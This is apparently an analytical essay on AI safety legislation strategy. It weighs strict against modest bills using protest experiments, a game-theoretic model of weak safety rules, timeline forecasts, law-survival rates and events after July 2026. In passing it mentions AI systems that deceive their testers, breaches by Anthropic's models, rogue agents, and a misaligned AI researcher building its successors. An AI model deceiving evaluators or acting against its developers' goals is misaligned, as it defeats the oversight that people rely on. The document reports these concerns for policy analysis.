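*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants first read about a group whose demands were either moderate or radical, and whose methods were either peaceful or extreme. They then read about a second, moderate group, described in the same words to everyone.

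In the climate experiment, participants read that the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. They also read that its members either organised peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group averaged 73 after participants read about the extreme methods and 69 after they read about the peaceful ones. The difference was about a seventh of a standard deviation, as in the animal rights experiment.

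The first group's demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This finding matters more for AI, because most disagreements among AI safety advocates are about what to demand. A peaceful campaign for a halt would probably neither make a transparency bill look much more moderate nor discredit it. The campaign itself might get less support than one with milder demands. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group was 2.5 when it wanted to end all human use of animal products, and 4.5 when it wanted better conditions on farms.

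Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may favour the positive effect, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Evidence from an actual campaign also suggests a positive effect. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. The fund gives money to disruptive climate activists, so it has an interest in this result. Everyone in Britain could see the protests, so the survey had no unexposed group for comparison, and other news in those weeks might also have caused the rise.

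Other experiments found no such benefit. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, reading about extreme protests lowered support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, with larger drops for more extreme actions, and did not help a moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two other studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, which found that extreme tactics alienated people from the activists but not from the wider cause. The studies all found that extreme tactics hurt the groups that use them, but their findings differ on how these tactics affect moderate groups and the wider cause, so they are a poor basis for choosing such tactics to help a moderate bill.

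### From survey respondents to legislators

The experiment with public policy graduates comes closest to testing legislators. More than half of the 641 participants said they had held a job that influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax fell by 17 percentage points when participants decided on the nudge first, almost the same as the 18-point drop in the general sample, so training in policy evidently did little to reduce the effect.

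But the survey respondents answered alone, within minutes, and nothing depended on their answers. A legislator votes in public after hearing from lobbyists, party leaders and staff. The effect could be smaller for legislators, because a good adviser would explain how little a disclosure law requires. It could also be larger, because a legislator can use the mild policy to tell worried voters that she has acted, without angering an industry that funds campaigns.

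Legislators also have limited time. If a committee can hear only one AI bill in a session, a mild bill may displace a strict one even if every member would vote for both. An opinion survey would not detect this, because no one's opinion has to change for it to happen.

Public opinion can still reach legislators indirectly. Climate Emergency Fund cites a 2009 study by Olzak and Soule as evidence that environmental protests led legislators to pay more attention to the environment. But legislators who pay attention to a problem can pass a weak law as easily as a strong one.

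The biggest difference is time. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein had people compare two proposals before either had taken effect. A law in force for years may have built up an agency, auditors or a cheaper technology, none of which exists in a survey. In the laboratory, a mild climate policy made a carbon tax less popular, but Linsenmeier and colleagues found that countries with a wider range of climate policies were more likely to adopt a carbon price. Both findings can be true if a mild policy competes with a strict one at first and helps it later. The risk to the strict policy would then be greatest when both proposals are before the same legislature in the same session. Illinois passed its audit requirement after other states had passed disclosure laws, so its legislators never had to choose between the two.

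### How a weak standard can make AI less safe

A weak rule can also do harm by changing how companies divide the work of making a product safe, even if it changes no one's opinion. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model of two companies. A creator builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

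The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree on how to share the revenue. The creator brings the technology to some level of safety. The specialist then either raises that level or leaves the market, in which case neither company earns anything. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each improvement costs more than the last.

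In the paper's main example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. If the creator reaches level *g* and the final level is *s*, the creator's profit is *s*/2 − *g*² and the specialist's is *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because adding any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

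Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeded, and requires nothing of the creator. The creator can now add no safety and rely on the law to make the specialist add the whole 0.49. The specialist's profit falls to only about 0.005, but that is still better than leaving the market. The creator's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

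| Rule | Safety added by the creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss can be larger. With the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe, and a minimum of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the creator does better by ignoring the rule. A minimum somewhat above 0.5 would make the product safer, but the creator would do only enough to keep the specialist in business and would take all the profit.

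Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version there is always a weak minimum for the specialist that backfires, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums widens as the creator's share grows. In their simulations of almost 50,000 games where companies choose both safety and performance, weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist also backfired.

When the standard also binds the creator, as in the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more than they did without regulation. They could not have reached this result by a private promise. If the creator had voluntarily raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would have made more money by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1. The creator would then have earned 0.125, less than if it had never tried. The law lets each company rely on the other to do its part, which may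 be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

The model assumes that a specialist that spends enough can make up for whatever safety the creator leaves out. That may be realistic for a chatbot that gives poor medical advice, but a hospital software company probably cannot repair an AI system that deceives its testers. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly. It shows how a weak rule could backfire, but it does not estimate how often real rules do.

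The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois avoid this problem because they put their main duties on AI developers. The risk is greater for laws on specific uses of AI, such as Colorado's new law, which leaves more of the work to the companies that use AI systems. The FRONTIER Act as introduced could push other states toward rules on those companies by limiting what states can require of developers. If the federal duties on developers started late or went unenforced, a state that wanted to act might be left with the kind of rule that causes this problem in the model.

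## How the time left before advanced AI changes the choice

If passing a mild law makes a strict one harder to pass at first and easier only later, the better choice depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous enough for the strict law to matter. An advocate who expects that danger by 2028 has perhaps two legislative sessions left, while one who expects it in the 2040s can plan for a long series of amendments.

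### How much time forecasters expect

Current forecasts range from about a year to several decades. The shortest come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027, and in that year, if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It asked when most of its panel would agree that AI could outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.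 The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. If it happens, they expect it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median among superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, was 2047.

The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, six months before the report that most influenced the AI Futures Project. For that report, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded in November that the company was making progress roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, though they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

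The short forecasts have also changed a great deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an earlier milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Eli Lifland's median was then January 2030, but he gave a 10 percent chance that the coder would not arrive until after October 2070.

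Naam thinks the forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon rely too much on benchmarks. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, and that the gap is growing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

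Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. These underestimates are a reason to take earlier dates for advanced AI seriously, though they don't prove that a forecast for 2050 is wrong. An advocate therefore has to consider anything from one year to more than twenty.

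### How long laws last

The evidence on how often governments undo their own policies is better. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found that Congress often restructures or ends federal programmes, especially when its party composition differs greatly from that of the Congress that created them. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes research by Berry and Howell on 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of being altered or ended, and a 1 percent chance of being ended outright. At those rates, about 90 percent of programmes would survive ten years, and 60 to 66 percent would survive unchanged. Programmes became safer as they aged, which fits Patashnik's view that the first decade is the most dangerous. But these programmes had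 budgets that people wanted to keep, so a duty that pays nobody could be less secure.

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) found that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. A federal AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would need support from both parties, so it would be the kind that later Congresses tend to amend. But the paper counted amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it, so supporters of a disclosure law who want it to grow stricter might welcome frequent amendments.

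Executive orders last longer than their reputation suggests. Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017) studied what determines their lifespan, and *Executive action that lasts* extended her analysis to orders issued between 1937 and 2021. Presidents never formally revoked most of these orders. A change of party in the White House tended to trigger revocations, but mainly of orders whose continuing effects a new president could still change. Biden's requirement that developers report safety tests was of this kind and lasted less than 15 months.

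A law can also become useless without being repealed. Galvin and Hacker call this "policy drift", in which a policy's results change because nobody updates its rules to fit new circumstances. A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would drift if developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer. Repeal rates therefore understate how quickly an AI law could lose its effect.

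### A simple calculation

Suppose that very capable AI arrives *T* years from now, and that a rule helps only if it is strict and in force at that time. An advocate can campaign for a strict bill now, or campaign for a modest one and hope that legislators strengthen it later. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the strict bill passes now | 0.20 |
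| *g* | Yearly repeal rate of a strict law passed now | 0.25 |
| *q* | Chance that the modest bill passes now | 0.60 |
| *u* | Yearly rate at which legislators upgrade the modest law to a strict one | 0.05 |
| *k* | Yearly repeal rate of the modest law | 0.03 |
| *h* | Yearly repeal rate of the upgraded law | 0.05 |

The strict bill first has to pass and then has to survive for *T* years. The chance of both is:

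p × e^(−gT)

With five years left before advanced AI, the bill has a 20 percent chance of passing and, if it passes, a 29 percent chance of surviving, so the chance that it does both is about 6 percent.

The modest route takes more steps. The bill passes with chance *q*. It then reaches some later time *s*, neither repealed nor upgraded, with chance e^(−(u+k)s). Legislators upgrade it at that time at rate *u*, and the strict version survives the remaining *T* − *s* years with chance e^(−h(T−s)). Adding up all the possible times of upgrade between now and year *T* gives:

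q × u × e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−(u+k−h)T)) / (u+k−h)

With two years left, the strict bill does better than the modest route, by 12 percent to 5 percent. With five years left, the modest route does better, by 11 percent to 6 percent, and with fifteen years left, by 17 percent to 0.5 percent. The two are equal at about three and a half years.

The values of *k* and *h* are close to Berry and Howell's rates. The value of *g*, 0.25, is much higher. At that rate, half of all strict laws would be gone in less than three years. Australia's carbon price and Colorado's first AI Act both lasted about two years, but they are well known partly because they failed. The European Union's duties on general-purpose AI models are fairly strict and have survived so far, so 0.25 may be too pessimistic.

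### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each pair of percentages gives the strict bill first and the modest route second.

| Change | 2 years left | 5 years left | 15 years left | Modest route leads after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12%, 5% | 6%, 11% | 0.5%, 17% | 3.5 years |
| Upgrades three times as frequent (*u* = 0.15) | 12%, 14% | 6%, 26% | 0.5%, 28% | 1.8 years |
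| Upgrades rare (*u* = 0.01) | 12%, 1% | 6%, 2% | 0.5%, 5% | 7.4 years |
| Strict law as durable as an upgraded one (*g* = 0.05) | 18%, 5% | 16%, 11% | 9%, 17% | 7.4 years |
| Upgraded law as fragile as a strict one (*h* = 0.25) | 12%, 4% | 6%, 7% | 0.5%, 5% | 4.5 years |
| If the first bill fails, a strict bill can still pass later, at 5% a year | 18%, 8% | 16%, 16% | 9%, 22% | 4.9 years |

People who expect a ratchet and people who expect lock-in disagree mostly about *u*. If upgrades are rare, the modest route takes more than seven years to overtake the strict one, and even then its chance of success is small. If upgrades are frequent, it overtakes the strict route in less than two years.

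The basic calculation assumes that an upgraded law is five times as durable as a strict law passed at the outset, which favours the modest route. That assumption would hold if the auditors and officials whose jobs the first law created went on to defend the second. Even without it, the modest route is still ahead at five years, because a law upgraded in year four has to survive only one more year.

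The basic calculation also has a less obvious bias toward the modest law, because it gives the strict campaign only one attempt but lets the modest law be upgraded in any year. In practice, a defeated strict bill can be reintroduced. The last row therefore assumes that a strict bill can pass later whichever bill failed first, which makes the two routes about equal at five years.

A waiting period matters too. Suppose a strict law takes effect two years after it passes, whichever route is taken. Neither route helps if AI arrives within two years. If AI arrives at five years, the modest route leads by only 7 percent to 6, because legislators would have to upgrade the law within the first three years. But if companies that already file reports could meet the stricter duties at once, only a strict law passed directly would have to wait, and only the modest route would have any chance of helping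 in the first two years.

The modest law might also do some good before anyone upgrades it, for example if incident reports lead a developer to suspend a dangerous model. With two years left, the modest bill has a 51 percent chance of having passed and still being in force without an upgrade. The two bills are then equally good if the modest law without an upgrade is worth 13 percent as much as a strict law. With one year left, it has to be worth 23 percent as much. Because the modest bill is three times as likely to pass, the law does not have to be very useful to change the result, though this will not persuade someone who thinks a disclosure law would be nearly useless in a crisis.

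An advocate who is unsure how much time is left should weigh each possibility by its probability rather than rely on her median forecast. Suppose she puts a 60 percent chance on two years and a 40 percent chance on fifteen. The strict bill is better at her median of two years. But averaged over both possibilities, the strict bill has a 7.5 percent chance of helping and the modest route has a 10 percent chance, because the modest route's lead at fifteen years is so large. The best objection to this is that she will have many other chances to pass laws if AI takes fifteen years, so what she does now matters most if it arrives soon.

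In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity come from no validated method and can make a guess look like a measurement. Their objection would also apply to using *p*, *u* and *g* for policy, since those values are guesses too. The calculation is useful mainly for finding out where two advocates disagree. If they agree on the date but choose different bills, they probably disagree about how often legislators upgrade modest laws or how long strict ones last.

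### When only a year or two is left

Short timelines leave little time to ratchet up a weak law. The parties to the Montreal Protocol took almost three years to move from a 50 percent cut to a ban, even though they had a procedure for tightening their limits. Illinois will not start its audits until 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher before then. The risk of repeal also matters less over a short period. At a repeal rate as high as 0.25 per year, a strict law still has a 61 percent chance of surviving two years, and what happens to it afterwards may not matter.

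Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend, and that using one with other goals to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They therefore call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they are right, a law that only requires a company to publish a report about such a system would be far too weak.

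The first argument for modest rules if advanced AI is close is that strict rules take a long time to write and apply. California's disclosure law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, while the FRONTIER Act's verification duty could take well over a year to start. If AI becomes dangerous in early 2028, a disclosure law passed in 2027 could be in force by then, but a licensing system probably could not.

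But a strict rule can be simple. A ban on training models above a certain size needs no auditors and few technical standards, and the European Union's new bans on sexual images began to apply about four months after the amending law took effect. The need for time to prepare is therefore a stronger argument against licensing and detailed standards than against a pause. The main obstacle to a pause is that few legislators currently support one, so *p* for such a bill may be far below 0.2.

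If advanced AI arrives in 2027, there will probably be too little time to pass any federal law. Someone who takes that date seriously might do better to work with powers that governments already have. The European Commission can already enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and state attorneys general can check whether developers follow their published frameworks. Illinois legislators could also bring their audits forward, though auditors would then have less time to prepare.

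An executive order is more attractive if advanced AI is near. The main threat to such an order is a change of party in the White House, and the next president does not take office until January 2029. Getting President Trump to sign a strict order would be difficult, but one signed in early 2027 would be fairly safe for about two years unless he changed his mind or a court struck it down.

Governments also have to justify what they do before they know how dangerous AI is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A disclosure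 law restricts companies very little, so it needs less justification, and it may produce the evidence needed to justify a stricter law.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare to regulate without yet regulating heavily. They recommend reporting duties, protected channels for whistleblowers, the capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Regulatory institutions take a long time to build, they argue, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late. This is a good reason to begin now if dangerous AI is five or ten years away, but a weaker one if it is one year away, because the new institutions would hardly have had time to hire staff.

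Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it would take too long to work should advanced AI arrive in 2027, or if it assumes that AI will arrive then and has no fallback. A campaign for disclosure alone is likely to take too long. A campaign for a pause has no fallback if it uses up its supporters' money and credibility within a year. An organisation could avoid both problems by spending little on support for disclosure bills while it prepares a stricter proposal.

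### Keeping a strict bill ready

One way to prepare is to draft the strict bill now and push for it after a serious incident. Public attention fades quickly after a disaster, and may be gone before sponsors can write a bill. After the Bhopal disaster, supporters of chemical reporting requirements could attach them to the Superfund renewal that Congress was already considering.

This strategy works better alongside a disclosure law. The upgrade rate *u* is the number of serious incidents per year, multiplied by the share the public learns about and the share of those that lead to a strict law. If there is one serious incident every two years, the public learns about half of them, and a fifth of those lead to a strict law, then *u* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05. A disclosure law that raised the share the public learns about to 90 percent would increase *u* to 0.09. If a ready draft also doubled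 the share of known incidents that lead to a strict law, *u* would be 0.18. Without a disclosure law, an advocate could still use the draft but would hear of fewer incidents.

Existing disclosure laws may not raise the public share much, because California keeps its incident reports confidential. In the calculation, confidential reports help only if the officials who read them can act on them or tell legislators what they contain.

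### What legislators did after July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by Anthropic's models, both disclosed in July 2026, are a partial test of this strategy. By early December, neither Congress nor any of the states discussed here had responded with a strict law on frontier developers.

A lack of draft legislation does not explain this. The text of SB 1047 had been available since 2024, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Much of their bill predated the attack, so it was ready when attention was high, but it stayed in committee.

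California revived AB 1405, its stalled bill for a register of AI auditors. This fits the idea that an incident helps bills that already exist, but AB 1405 was a mild bill.

Congress's response to a different scandal shows what else a ready bill needs. In late October, newspapers reported new evidence about Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer accused of helping restricted AI chips reach China. Several chip export bills already existed, and Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers soon circulated revised versions to attach to the yearly defence bill, one of which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both supported adding chip restrictions. Congress had not passed them by 1 December, but they had come closer to becoming law in a month than the FRONTIER Act had in four.

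The chip bills had advantages that a frontier safety bill lacked. Both parties already worried about China, and the chip bills could be attached to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. The July incidents killed nobody, and they happened just before members began months of campaigning. A bill prepared for use after an incident may therefore need sponsors in both parties and a larger bill to attach it to, as well as a finished text.

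The Commerce Department moved faster than Congress because it already controlled chip exports. On 16 November it issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it added Megaspeed to a list of companies subject to export restrictions. The department may have been working on the rule before the scandal. Still, an agency with existing powers could act within weeks. This is an argument for passing a modest law that gives officials some emergency authority as well as a duty to collect reports.

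Some members of Congress are preparing to respond faster next time. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress. It has no power to demand documents, so it will depend on what companies choose to share unless the law requires them to report. Disputes over which committees oversee AI could also slow Congress down. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own authority.

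The incidents may have influenced the elections more than the legislation of 2026. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. Many may have been thinking of electricity bills or local construction rather than rogue agents. But the new majorities have promised hearings on how companies disclose safety incidents, and a group of business leaders has asked Congress for mandatory incident reports and the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

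Most of this will come before legislators only in 2027, at least six months after the July attack. That delay hardly matters if *T* is fifteen years, but it takes up a quarter of the time if *T* is two. Utah may be among the first states to show whether the delay produced anything stricter. Doug Fiefia's disclosure bill had no audit provisions when it failed there in February, but Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are now considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors.
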